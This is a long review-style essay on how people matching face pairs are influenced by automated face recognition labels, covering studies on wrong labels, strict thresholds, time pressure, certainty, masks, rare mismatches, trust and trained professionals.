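Comparing a person's answers to the same pair before and after they see a machine's suggestion removes the problem of hard pairs. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people in five European countries and showed each of them 30 pairs of faces. Participants first said whether the faces belonged to the same person, answering "no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes". They then saw the machine's suggestion on the same scale, with its similarity score, and could change their answer. People who have already answered may be less willing to follow a machine than reviewers who see its label first.

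The researchers chose the pairs after a preliminary study in which 162 people rated 540 pairs. The "Hard Set" contained pairs with average ratings at or very near "not sure", and the "Normal Set" contained pairs that people were slightly less uncertain about. Each set had 24 match pairs and 6 mismatch pairs.

The suggestions came from two networks whose combined answers were more than 95% accurate. To simulate worse machines, the researchers replaced the similarity score s with 1 − s on as many pairs as needed. This turned a confident right answer into an equally confident wrong one. For example, a score of 0.9, displayed as "yes", became 0.1, displayed as "no". One machine was right on 95% of pairs, another on 50% and a third on 5%. Castillo Ocaranza, one of the three researchers, describes the third as a simulated malfunction. Twenty people took part in each combination of machine and set,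 and the table gives their average accuracy before and after they saw the suggestions.

| Machine's accuracy | Normal Set, before and after | Hard Set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 67% → 67% | 57% → 57% |
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On the Normal Set, the reversed advice lowered people's accuracy by only 3 points. On the Hard Set, it lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than twice the gain from the accurate machine, and left people well below the 50% expected from guessing. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that on difficult tasks a bad machine misleads people more than a good one helps them.

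Part of this difference arises because people on the Hard Set were right slightly more often than wrong, so a machine that was nearly always wrong contradicted them more often than one that was nearly always right. If people's errors and the machine's were unrelated, the accurate machine could have raised people's accuracy by at most about 37 points, after subtracting the few right answers it would have made wrong. It raised accuracy by 7. The reversed machine could have lowered accuracy by about 49 points, and it lowered it by 16. People thus followed the accurate machine in about one disagreement in five and the reversed one in about one in three. Some difference remains, but it was measured in groups of 20 people whose individual scores varied widely.

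When the machine's suggestions were reversed, people kept their answer on 74% of the hard pairs and moved towards the suggestion on 22%. Because 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, most of the reversed suggestions wrongly labelled the photographs as different people. The resulting errors must therefore have been mostly missed matches, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often reversed advice would lead people to a false match.

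After the task, people who had worked on the Normal Set rated more accurate machines as more useful. Accuracy made much less difference to the ratings from people who had worked on the Hard Set.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested machines whose accuracy changed during the task, either rising from 5% to 50% and then 95%, or falling in the reverse order. In most of these groups, people's accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. The exception was the group that saw the Normal Set with a deteriorating machine and no notice of the change, where accuracy fell from 71% to 67%. Among people who received a neutral notice that a different machine was taking over, it fell from 70% to 69%. The researchers infer that a good start can create automation bias and that a simple notice prevents it. They may be right, but a three-point difference between two groups of 20 is weak evidence.

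### Overruling right labels

In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people made fewer errors by accepting wrong labels than by rejecting right ones. Those who saw the labels made about 14 errors each on 84 pairs. Only two pairs had wrong labels, so at least 12 of the errors came from rejecting a right label. People would have scored 97.6% instead of 83.5% if they had accepted every label, and the experimenters had effectively told them so.

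In all of these experiments with an accurate machine, people who had its help were still less accurate than the machine itself. With a system that was 95% accurate, Carragher and colleagues' participants averaged 91.3%, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' averaged 80% and 65% on their two sets. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Carragher and Hancock's data, comparing people's performance with statistical models that combine a person's judgement with a machine's. The models ranged from efficient to very inefficient, and people performed most like the least efficient ones.

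Accuracy varied widely between individuals. Of the 160 people tested by Carragher and colleagues, 74 matched or beat the system's 95%, and 15 of them made no errors. Of the 37 who scored exactly 95%, only eight had accepted every label, while another eight had corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two of its right answers. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 30 of 94 people beat Facenet's accuracy in the block without predictions, and between 30 and 40 did so in each block with them. Seeing the predictions raised the group's average accuracy but did not enable many more people to outperform Facenet.

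To be more accurate than the machine, a person has to recognise which of its answers are wrong. An accurate system is right in most disagreements, so someone who overrules its label whenever a pair looks clear enough will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

Adding human judgement to a good machine's can still improve accuracy. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used existing answers to 84 pairs from the same test that Carragher and Hancock used. The 73 participants included 27 forensic face examiners, and none of them had seen a machine's answer. For each person, the researchers averaged the certainty ratings with a network's similarity scores and computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the measure of discrimination that Howard and colleagues also used. The network alone scored 0.947 out of 1. Averaging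 improved on this when the person's own score was at least about 0.855, which is 0.092 below the network's. For most people below that level, averaging gave a worse result than the network alone.

When Phillips and colleagues combined judgements only for people above the cut-off and used the network's answer for everyone else, the average rose to 0.969. So a person who is clearly less accurate than the machine can still improve the result, provided the gap is not too wide and a formula combines their judgements. People can add less as systems improve, however. The newer Surrey system made no errors on this test, so no human contribution could have improved its answers.

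### How a better average can hide more missed errors

The figures below, from Carragher and colleagues, are the average number of errors per person on a set of 40 pairs, broken down by whether the system was right.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 38 pairs that the system got right | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 pairs that the system got wrong | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All 40 pairs | 7.1 | 3.5 |

The labels prevented about four errors on the 38 pairs the system labelled correctly and caused about half an error on the two it labelled wrongly. Average accuracy gives every pair the same weight, so it rose by 9 points, even though accuracy fell by 22 points on the two pairs where people needed to correct the system.

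The system alone would have made two errors. On average, people corrected 1.1 of them and added 2.6 of their own. Carragher and colleagues therefore argue that such a team should be judged by whether it does better than both the person and the machine working alone, and that improvement over the person's unaided score is the wrong measure. By that measure, someone who accepted every label would look like an excellent reviewer without catching any of the system's errors.

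The more accurate the system, the less its errors affect people's average accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong on 100 of 100,000 pairs, and the figures from this experiment apply. People would judge 78 of those 100 pairs correctly without a label and 56 if they saw the wrong label first. The 22 extra mistakes would lower overall accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, while right labels on the other 99,900 pairs would raise it by more than 10.

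## Whether people can see the errors a machine makes

A reviewer can miss a false match because the two faces look alike or because the label "same" influenced the decision. Both causes seem to have contributed to errors in the experiment by Carragher and colleagues. Of the face pairs the system got wrong, people misjudged 22% without a label and 44% with the wrong one. Removing the label would help only with the additional errors people made when they saw it.

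Edakoth and colleagues measured the effect of resemblance alone. They collected false matches from four commercial algorithms and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers, without labels or information about the algorithms' accuracy.

### False matches without a label

Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so Edakoth and colleagues sorted the pairs by false match rate instead. They ran every algorithm on passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people and found the four thresholds at which each one accepted one mismatch pair in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million.

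The thresholds divide an algorithm's false matches into three security ranges. Pairs in the lowest range score high enough to pass the one-in-1,000 threshold but not the one-in-10,000 threshold. Pairs in the highest range pass the one-in-100,000 threshold but not the one-in-a-million threshold.

After removing twins, the researchers took the three highest-scoring usable mismatch pairs from each range for each algorithm. They added three match pairs that scored just above the one-in-a-million threshold, making a test of 12 pairs per algorithm. All the photographs showed the face from the front with a neutral expression and even lighting, so poor images could not explain the reviewers' mistakes.

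About 200 volunteers took each test on a tablet. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. On the seven-point certainty scale, "not sure" again counted as "different".

| Security range | Strictest threshold the pairs pass | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
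| Highest | 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

For the middle range, d′ and c give a false alarm rate of about 10%, since z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c = −1.26.

Reviewers detected about 91% of the false matches in the lowest range and 79% in the highest. The share they missed more than doubled, but Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that detection "dropped by more than half". Most of the change came between the middle and highest ranges. The 95% confidence intervals for d′ in the lowest range (1.72 to 1.91) and the middle range (1.62 to 1.78) overlap, while the interval for the highest range (1.16 to 1.31) is well below both.

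The criterion (c) fell too, and Edakoth and colleagues infer that reviewers leaned less towards "different" on pairs from the highest range. This is doubtful, because the pairs came in random order and nobody told the reviewers which range a pair belonged to. The simpler explanation is that the faces in the highest range looked more alike, which led to more false alarms. The hit rate was 67% for all three ranges because the same match pairs were used for each. When only the false alarm rate rises, c falls by half as much as d′, and here d′ fell by 0.57 and c by 0.28.

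These pairs were also harder than those in the newer Glasgow test, a standard test whose makers chose pairs with the help of an algorithm and human raters. On that test, d′ is between 1.64 and 1.75.

The reviewers' hit rate was 67%. They rejected or were unsure about the other third of the match pairs, although the algorithms had scored these pairs higher than any of the mismatch pairs. If such reviewers could overrule the system, they would stop about four in five of its hardest false matches but also turn away many people it had correctly recognised.

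### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

Raising the threshold removes the false matches with the lowest scores, which are mostly the ones people can spot, without making any pair of faces harder to tell apart. About 2,090 people form roughly 2.2 million pairs. An algorithm that accepts one mismatch pair in 1,000 would make about 2,200 false matches among them, and one that accepts one in 100,000 would make about 22. The algorithm rates those 22 as the closest look-alikes in the collection, and the experiment suggests that people see much of the same resemblance.

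A larger collection contains even closer look-alikes. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on false matches that pass the one-in-a-million threshold, but their collection was too small to supply enough of them.

A stricter threshold still lets through fewer errors in total, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system compares a million mismatch pairs, and reviewers accept false matches at the rates in the table. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the system makes 1,000 false matches, of which about 900 fall in the lowest range, 90 in the middle, 9 in the highest and 1 above it. Reviewers would accept about 77 from the lowest range, 9 from the middle and 2 from the highest, or 88 altogether. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the system makes 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept two or three.

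On these good photographs, none of the four algorithms missed more than about 1% of match pairs, even at the strictest threshold.

Missed matches may also be easier for a reviewer to correct. Barragan and colleagues point out that they can result from a mask, an injury, make-up or a bad photograph, and a person can often see that cause. A false match under a strict threshold, however, probably involves two people who share the features that humans notice most. A border officer may therefore be more useful for clearing genuine travellers the gate has rejected than for catching impostors it has accepted.

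### Differences between algorithms

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but reviewers found some algorithms' errors harder to see than others'. In the highest range, the published values of d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. There was no significant difference in the middle range. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that, before buying an algorithm, organisations that rely on human review should consider how visible its errors are.

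Algorithms plausibly differ in this way. The Lucy Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that face recognition models often disagree with one another. But each of the percentages above comes from only three pairs of faces. Testing two hundred reviewers shows how hard those three pairs are, but not how hard the algorithm's other false matches would be. A single pair could account for the gap between the best and worst algorithms. For example, if reviewers accepted two pairs 17% of the time and a third, unusually close pair 53% of the time, the average would be 29%.

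The overall result has a similar weakness. The four tests contained 39 different pairs, 33 of which were mismatches. Three of the pairs in the highest range appeared in two tests each, so the 21% figure comes from nine pairs.

Some features of the design probably made reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be at work. Nine of the 12 pairs were mismatches, which may have encouraged people to answer "different", and the scoring counted "not sure" as a detected error. Photographs in real use are also often worse. But the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each range, so reviewers might catch more of the other false matches in those ranges. Edakoth and colleagues also expect trained examiners to do better. The experiment covered only one-to-one comparisons, though the researchers expect the same decline with candidate lists.

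The largest difference from real work is the missing label, whose influence would come on top of the resemblance.

### What people notice and algorithms ignore

Some machine errors involve faces that do not closely resemble each other. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, on pairs that most people would probably reject at a glance. They used software to alter photographs of 302 people, making the men look female and the women look male. Each system then compared the altered face with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person.

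Five of the six systems still matched at least 88% of these pairs. The sixth matched 43% of the altered men and 30% of the altered women. When the researchers changed the apparent race of the faces from white to black, the results varied more, from almost no matches with one system to matches for 76% of the altered men with another. The system that did best on ordinary face matching tests, with six errors in 700 pairs, was among the most likely to match the altered faces.

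Hancock and colleagues attribute this to the networks' training, which teaches them to ignore changes in lighting, angle, expression and age. The networks that do this best may also ignore differences that people treat as decisive. People notice a face's apparent sex and race whether or not the task requires it, and a difference in either suggests to them that they are looking at a different person.

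The experiment is limited as evidence about errors because the altered picture came from the same person, so declaring a match was not clearly wrong. The alteration also did not fully work on men, and one system's classifier still labelled 41 of the 170 as male. Hancock and colleagues tested people only on unaltered photographs and relied on earlier research for how people would respond to altered ones. The results do show that an extremely accurate system can give high scores to faces that look quite different to a person.

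People and networks also differ in the details they use. According to earlier research reviewed in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, people rely most on the eyes, then the mouth and nose, though the eyebrows may matter even more than the eyes. If networks rely on other details, that would help explain why Phillips and colleagues could improve on a network's accuracy by adding the judgements of less accurate people.

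The overlap between human and machine judgements is harder to establish. In Hancock and colleagues' ordinary matching tests, the correlation between the systems' scores and human accuracy averaged 0.41 for match pairs and 0.27 for mismatch pairs, where higher values mean more agreement about which pairs are difficult. The systems' scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 and 0.57). *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022), which included photographs of identical twins, found a moderately strong relationship between how similar a network and people judged the faces to be.

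In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) found a different result for mismatch pairs. They compared 177 people, including forensic examiners and people with exceptional face recognition ability, with ten openly available networks on a test for forensic scientists. For match pairs, the faces that looked most alike to people tended to get higher scores from the networks (an average correlation of 0.27). For mismatch pairs, the correlation was −0.19, so the pairs that looked least alike to people tended to get higher scores.

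If that were true of mismatch pairs in general, a stricter threshold would leave errors that are easier for people to see. Edakoth and colleagues found the opposite. Their experiment used commercial algorithms and 33 mismatch pairs, compared with seven in Towler and colleagues' test, so it is the better guide to false matches under strict thresholds. Towler and colleagues also argue more broadly that people can catch a machine's errors only to the extent that their own errors are different. This argument does not depend on the negative correlation.

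### Obvious errors with a wrong label

An error that people can easily see without a label is a good test of the label's influence. In their Experiment 3, Carragher and Hancock created two simulated systems that made different errors. They used the unaided answers of 383 earlier participants to find the easiest and hardest pairs in each set of 84. One system mislabelled eight of the easiest pairs and the other mislabelled eight of the hardest, in both cases four match pairs and four mismatch pairs. Both systems were therefore right on 90.5% of pairs, and participants knew this figure. As in the earlier experiments, everybody judged one set unaided and then the other with labels.

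| Group | People | Unaided accuracy on the pairs chosen as errors (earlier participants) | Accuracy on all pairs, before and with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong on easy pairs | 38 | 89% to 99% | 75.3% → 82.9% |
| System wrong on hard pairs | 47 | 22% to 70% | 76.5% → 83.1% |
| No labels | 45 | – | 76.0% → 75.7% |

Carragher and Hancock expected the first group to beat its system. On average, about 96% of people had judged each easy pair correctly without help. Someone who did equally well on those pairs and accepted the labels on all the other pairs would score more than 99%. The group averaged 82.9%, below the 90.5% they would have scored by accepting every label. The labels helped them no more than they helped the second group.

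Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when their labels were wrong and rose when the other system labeled them correctly. The fall was larger than the changes in the group without labels, which were under three percentage points. All three conditions used the same pairs, and nearly everybody could judge them correctly unaided, so the extra mistakes must have come from the labels and not from how alike the faces looked. This evidence comes from about 300 answers to 16 pairs whose labels the experimenters had reversed.

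The group's members made about 14 errors each on 84 pairs. At most eight of these could have come from accepting a wrong label, so at least six came from rejecting a right one. Carragher and colleagues note that seeing a system make an obvious error can lead people to distrust its other answers. Some participants may have noticed a few obviously wrong labels and then overruled the system where it was right, though the experiment did not test this.

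The results also bear on whether people lean towards the label on every pair or simply copy it on some, which Howard and colleagues' data left open. Wrong labels lowered accuracy more on hard pairs than on easy ones. If people copied the label on a fixed share of pairs, whatever the faces looked like, accuracy would fall more on easy pairs, because people get more of those right without a label. For example, copying a wrong label 10% of the time would lower accuracy by almost 10 points on pairs that 96% of people get right, but by only 4.5 points on pairs that 45% get right.

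A shift in the criterion fits better. If a wrong label moved everybody's criterion by 0.5 towards the wrong answer, accuracy would fall from 96% to 89% on the easy pairs and from 45% to 27% on the hard ones. The pattern would be similar if people copied the label mainly when they were unsure, and Carragher and Hancock suggest that people relied on the system most when they were least certain.

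## When, and for whom, the machine's answer weighs most

Carragher and Hancock suggest that people rely on a label most when they are unsure. If so, its influence should grow when a pair is harder to judge. Hua and colleagues tested this by limiting how long people could look at the faces, and also recorded how certain each person was before the label appeared.

### Time pressure

In one experiment, 129 adults in the United States saw 78 pairs of faces, a third of them for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. After each pair disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and said whether their answer was definite, probable or a guess. They then saw the system's label beside their own answer and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

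Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. The experimenters produced that figure by reversing the system's answer on six pairs with scores close to the threshold, one match pair and one mismatch pair for each time limit. Across participants, every pair appeared under every time limit.

The labels raised overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the system's own accuracy. The next table gives the results for each time limit. Its last column shows the drop in accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs as a share of the starting accuracy on those pairs.

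| Viewing time | Accuracy before the label | Accuracy after the label | Relative fall on wrongly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31% |

After people saw the machine's label, their accuracy rose by 14.8 points when they had two seconds and by 12.2 points when they had ten, a statistically significant difference. They also changed more of their answers with two seconds (17.7%) than with ten (14.8%). But people with two seconds had made more errors to begin with. As a share of initial errors, the gain was similar, at about 40% with two or five seconds and 38% with ten. So people under time pressure needed the label more, but there is little sign that they gave it more weight when they disagreed with it.

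Wrong labels seem to have done less harm when people had ten seconds, but this could be chance. If time pressure made no difference to the harm, differences at least this large would appear in about 29 of 100 such experiments. Each person saw only two wrong labels per time limit, or six altogether, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier version by Hua and colleagues, which used the short form of the newer Glasgow test, showed the same general pattern but did not reach significance, perhaps because participants did too well unaided.

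People could no longer see the faces when they made their second decision, so they had only their memory and sense of certainty to weigh against the label. A reviewer with both photographs still on the screen could look again. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people weigh a label against a judgement they have already made than of how well they check a label. It also could not show whether people look less carefully when a label is present, because everyone looked at the faces before seeing the label. Hua and colleagues cite a medical experiment in which people with an automated aid did search X-rays less when they were short of time.

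### Certainty

People changed their answer to agree with the label much more often when they had been guessing than when they had been certain.

| First answer | Accuracy of first answers | Switched to a right label | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 63% | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 74% | 7% | 7% |

These percentages understate the labels' influence because they include pairs where a person's first answer already matched the label, so the person could not switch to it. On the wrongly labelled pairs, people switched in 138 of 774 answers, which lowered accuracy by about 18 points. That drop was roughly 40% of their starting accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen from about 45% to about 27%. On the other pairs, starting accuracy was about 67%.

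When people disagreed with the machine's label, they deferred to it about 49% of the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right labels from wrong ones. Assuming they started at 45% on the wrongly labelled pairs at every level of certainty, they deferred to right labels in about 70% of disagreements when guessing, 45% when fairly sure and 28% when certain.

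It makes sense to rely more on advice when unsure, and these participants arguably relied on it too little. When a participant and the system disagreed, the system was right about nine times out of ten, and nearly as often when the participant felt certain.

However, people who rely on the label only when unsure will still miss many of the system's errors. The wrongly labelled pairs were hard even without a label, and Edakoth and colleagues found that the closest look-alikes, which get past strict thresholds, are also the false matches people find hardest to detect. Reviewers are therefore likely to be least certain, and most willing to accept the label, on many of the pairs the system gets wrong.

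People behave similarly when they can choose whether to see a label. In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people request the system's answer on half of the pairs. Participants requested it 26.5% of the time, presumably when they were unsure, and agreed with it more often than with labels that appeared automatically. When the requested label was wrong, they did no better than when a wrong label appeared automatically.

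### Covered faces

Covering part of a face also makes it harder to match. Barragan and colleagues used software to place a plain grey mask over the lower half of one face in each pair, then gave 50 people the 12-pair test with randomly assigned labels. Another 51 people saw the same pairs and labels without masks, and 49 saw unmasked faces without labels. The table compares the two groups that saw labels.

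| | No mask, "different" | No mask, "same" | Mask, "different" | Mask, "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 82% | 52% | 59% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 21% | 13% | 33% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.66 | 1.74 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The criterion differed between the two labels by 0.21 without masks and by 0.45 with them. Most of the extra influence was on mismatch pairs. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the false alarm rate by 5 percentage points for unmasked faces and by 20 points for masked ones, a significantly larger increase. Each masked rate comes from only about 150 answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

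The larger shift with masks is close to what a sensible reviewer would do, although it looks like a stronger bias. By the formula for the ideal difference in criterion, a label of given reliability should have more influence when the reviewer's own sensitivity is lower. Average d′ fell from 1.70 without masks to 0.93 with them, so the ideal difference would be about 1.8 times as large with masks, and the observed difference was 2.1 times as large. Participants had no feedback to show them that the labels were random, and it was reasonable to rely on the labels more when half of one face was hidden.

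More surprisingly, masks did not make people feel less certain, although they lowered accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average distance from "not sure" was 1.88 both with and without masks. Barragan and colleagues conclude that reviewers may not keep track of how much of a decision comes from the faces and how much from the label.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people follow labels when they are unsure, but the two experiments measured certainty at different times. Hua and colleagues asked people how certain they were before the label appeared and again afterwards, and the share of "definitely" answers rose from 34% to 44%. Barragan and colleagues asked only while the label was on the screen. The masks may have made people less certain, and the labels may then have restored their certainty. The experiment cannot confirm this because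 nobody judged masked faces without labels. If this explanation is right, asking reviewers how sure they are after they have seen the label will partly measure their agreement with the machine.

### When mismatches are rare

Since impostors are rare at borders, officers may expect almost every pair to match and so accept a wrong "same" label more easily.

In the second experiment of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje and colleagues varied the share of mismatch pairs. The 78 participants judged three sets of 40 pairs while seeing Facenet's predictions. Mismatch pairs made up 50% of one set, 10% of another and 5% of the third. Participants did not know these shares or the system's accuracy. Three predictions in each set were wrong, so the system was 92.5% accurate in all three.

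The share of mismatch pairs had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much wrong labels harmed it. It did affect the criterion, as people leaned little or not at all in the balanced set but clearly towards "same" in the other two.

This is weak evidence that rarity makes no difference to people's reliance on wrong labels. The 10% set contained four mismatch pairs and the 5% set contained two. Only one in each set had a wrong label, so the result for rare impostors wrongly accepted by the system depends on one pair of faces per set. Kokje and colleagues also could not use the same pairs in all three sets, so differences in difficulty could have hidden an effect or created one. The statistical estimates are too imprecise to rule out that wrong labels did far more harm in the 10% set than in the balanced one, or considerably less.

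Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when mismatches are rare. A person who answered "same" to every pair in the 5% set would have missed both mismatches but still scored 95%, more than the system's 92.5%. The number of people who beat the system rose from 13 in the balanced set to 26 in the 10% set and 29 in the 5% set, but this does not necessarily mean that people performed better.

Earlier experiments without machine labels had mixed results on whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Kokje and colleagues point out that in the one experiment that found a clear increase in misses, Papesh and Goldinger told participants after each decision whether they were right. When most pairs match, such feedback could teach people that "same" is usually correct.

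*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* also found that people shown the machine's labels leaned towards answering "same" when 10% of pairs were mismatches. According to Kokje and colleagues' summary, this leaning was stronger when people saw a plain "same" or "different" than when they saw only a similarity score. The participants knew that mismatches were rare, and the study had no comparison set with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so the rarity may not have caused the leaning.

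### Trust in the system

People also differ in how readily they accept a machine's answer. Carragher and colleagues studied this in their experiment with the 95% accurate system. After the unaided half of the test, the 160 participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the system to match faces and how confident they were in their own ability. Each person's "relative trust in automation" was the first rating minus the second.

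People with higher relative trust benefited more from the labels. The correlation between relative trust and improvement, measured as a share of the improvement each person could have made, was 0.32. When asked directly, 130 people said they trusted the system to help them and 30 said they did not. The median gain in accuracy was 10 percentage points (4 of 40 pairs) among those who trusted it and 6.25 points (2.5 pairs) among those who did not.

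Trust had the opposite effect on pairs the system got wrong. The two groups did about equally well on these pairs without labels, averaging 1.55 and 1.57 right out of two. When they saw the wrong labels, people who trusted the system averaged 1.06 and those who did not averaged 1.33. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the group that did not trust the system was small.

Trusting the system can raise a reviewer's score while making them worse at catching its errors. Suppose a reviewer judges 40 pairs, of which the system labels 38 correctly and two incorrectly. Unaided, the reviewer would get an average of 32 of the 38 and 1.5 of the two right. Suppose also that when the reviewer disagrees with the system, they accept its label at the same rate whether the label is right or wrong.

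| Share of disagreements in which the reviewer accepts the label | Right answers out of 40 | System errors caught out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 35.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 38 | 0 |

Each increase in trust improves the score because far more labels are right than wrong. Catching more errors without losing this benefit takes skill at telling right labels from wrong ones. In the experiment, the 74 people who matched or beat the system had averaged 86% without labels, compared with 79% for everyone else. They also tended to trust the system, so the best results probably came from both skill and trust.

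People were poor judges of their own skill. Their confidence in their general ability to match faces did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. They averaged 82% in the unaided half but estimated afterwards that they had scored 64%. Certainty about a particular pair was somewhat more informative. In the time pressure experiment, "definitely" answers were right 74% of the time and guesses 57%. An employer who chose reviewers for their self-confidence might therefore not get those best able to correct the system.

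The experiment measured trust but did not change it, so it cannot show that increasing someone's trust in the system would have the same effects. Trust also changed with use. Of the 30 people who had said they did not trust the system to help, 14 said afterwards that it had, although they received no feedback on their answers.

### Professionals

Most participants in these experiments had no training in face matching. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) compared 28 professionals with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Seventeen of the professionals were facial examiners, who make slow, detailed comparisons for forensic work. Three were facial reviewers, who make many quick decisions, two were police investigators, and six fell into none of these groups.

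Participants judged 40 pairs from the newer Glasgow test. For each pair they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw a label, rated their trust in it from 0 to 100, and answered again. Half of the labels were wrong. Ng told participants only that the system's reliability was unknown.

| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right labels | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy with wrong labels | 71.8% | 68.2% |
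| Sensitivity (d′) with right labels | 2.93 | 2.23 |
| Sensitivity (d′) with wrong labels | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Average trust in right labels | 55 | 72 |
| Average trust in wrong labels | 35 | 52 |

The professionals were about 8 points more accurate than the novices when labels were right. When labels were wrong, their lead shrank to less than 4 points and was no longer statistically significant, so training and experience did not stop wrong labels from influencing them.

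Professionals and novices switched to a wrong answer at nearly the same rate. Professionals did so on 14.8% of match pairs and 8.8% of mismatch pairs, and novices on 15.5% and 9.4%. Professionals' accuracy differed more between right and wrong labels (24 points against 19), but this doesn't show that they were easier to mislead, because part of each gap came from the help that right labels gave. Over all labels, right and wrong, professionals changed their answers less often.

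Professionals also trusted the labels less, but this gave them little measurable protection. Both groups rated wrong labels about 20 points lower than right ones. They gave these ratings after their own first answers, most of which were probably right, so wrong labels contradicted those answers more often. The lower ratings may therefore show only that people disagreed with the labels, not that they had spotted many of the errors. In both groups, people changed their answers more often when they had been less confident in them, as Hua and colleagues also found.

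Professionals' scores on a questionnaire about their general inclination to trust machines did not predict how much they trusted these particular labels. As a group, the professionals scored slightly higher than novices on the questionnaire but trusted the labels less. In another of Ng's experiments, people's trust in a particular label predicted their answers, but their general inclination to trust machines did not.

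With 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in susceptibility. It also mixed several occupations, so it does not show how the 17 examiners alone would have done. Experts also have good reason to ignore a system that is wrong half the time. Examiners who have worked for months with an accurate system might trust its next answer far more.

### What is known about trained examiners

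*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that examiners made fewer errors than untrained people when reviewing candidate lists. They picked a wrong face less often, but missed the right one as often as everyone else. This advantage should especially help them correct false matches, which requires seeing that two similar faces belong to different people. However, the study did not measure how far a "same" label would have moved the examiners' answers.

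Fingerprint examination is a closer parallel for how machines influence experts. Examiners use a search system that lists similar prints, with the most similar first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled these lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. So a machine's ranking can direct trained specialists' attention, though comparing fingerprints and comparing faces take different skills.

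More skilled professionals do not always rely more on a machine. Ng cites an experiment on airport baggage screening in which an automated aid improved novices' performance but not professionals'. Experts in face matching may likewise disregard a machine's correct answers because they trust their own judgement, which would limit how much an accurate system helps them.

There is little evidence that people with unusually good natural ability resist labels better. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) asked 195 people to watch short videos of someone walking down a corridor and decide whether a photograph showed the same person. Before deciding, participants sometimes read a statement that it did or did not, supposedly from somebody with exceptional face recognition ability. When the faces did match, being told so made people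 more accurate, more confident and faster. Better scores on a standard face memory test did not reduce the statements' influence.

Participants in that experiment had to remember the face in the video, and the advice supposedly came from a person. The experiment suggests that moderately better face-recognition ability offers no protection, but it provides almost no evidence about exceptional ability, because only one of the 195 participants scored highly enough to count as a super-recogniser.

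Examiners' unaided accuracy is thus much better documented than their response to a label. The largest gap in the research is how examiners respond, with their usual time and tools, when a system they have learned to rely on makes one of its rare errors. Even researchers studying police software often recruit outsiders. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) reproduced the search screen of the Italian police's face recognition system but tested 180 untrained people, most in their twenties. They wanted to separate the effects of the screen from those of expertise, and they note that most of the system's operators are not experts in face matching.

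## Experiments in which people were told the machine could be wrong

One obvious precaution is to warn reviewers before they start that the machine makes mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann did this in all three of their experiments, and in each one accuracy was still lower with wrong labels than with right ones. Their study is the main evidence that labels influence people even after a warning. But because everyone was warned, it did not measure how much the warning helped.

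### Ignoring the labels

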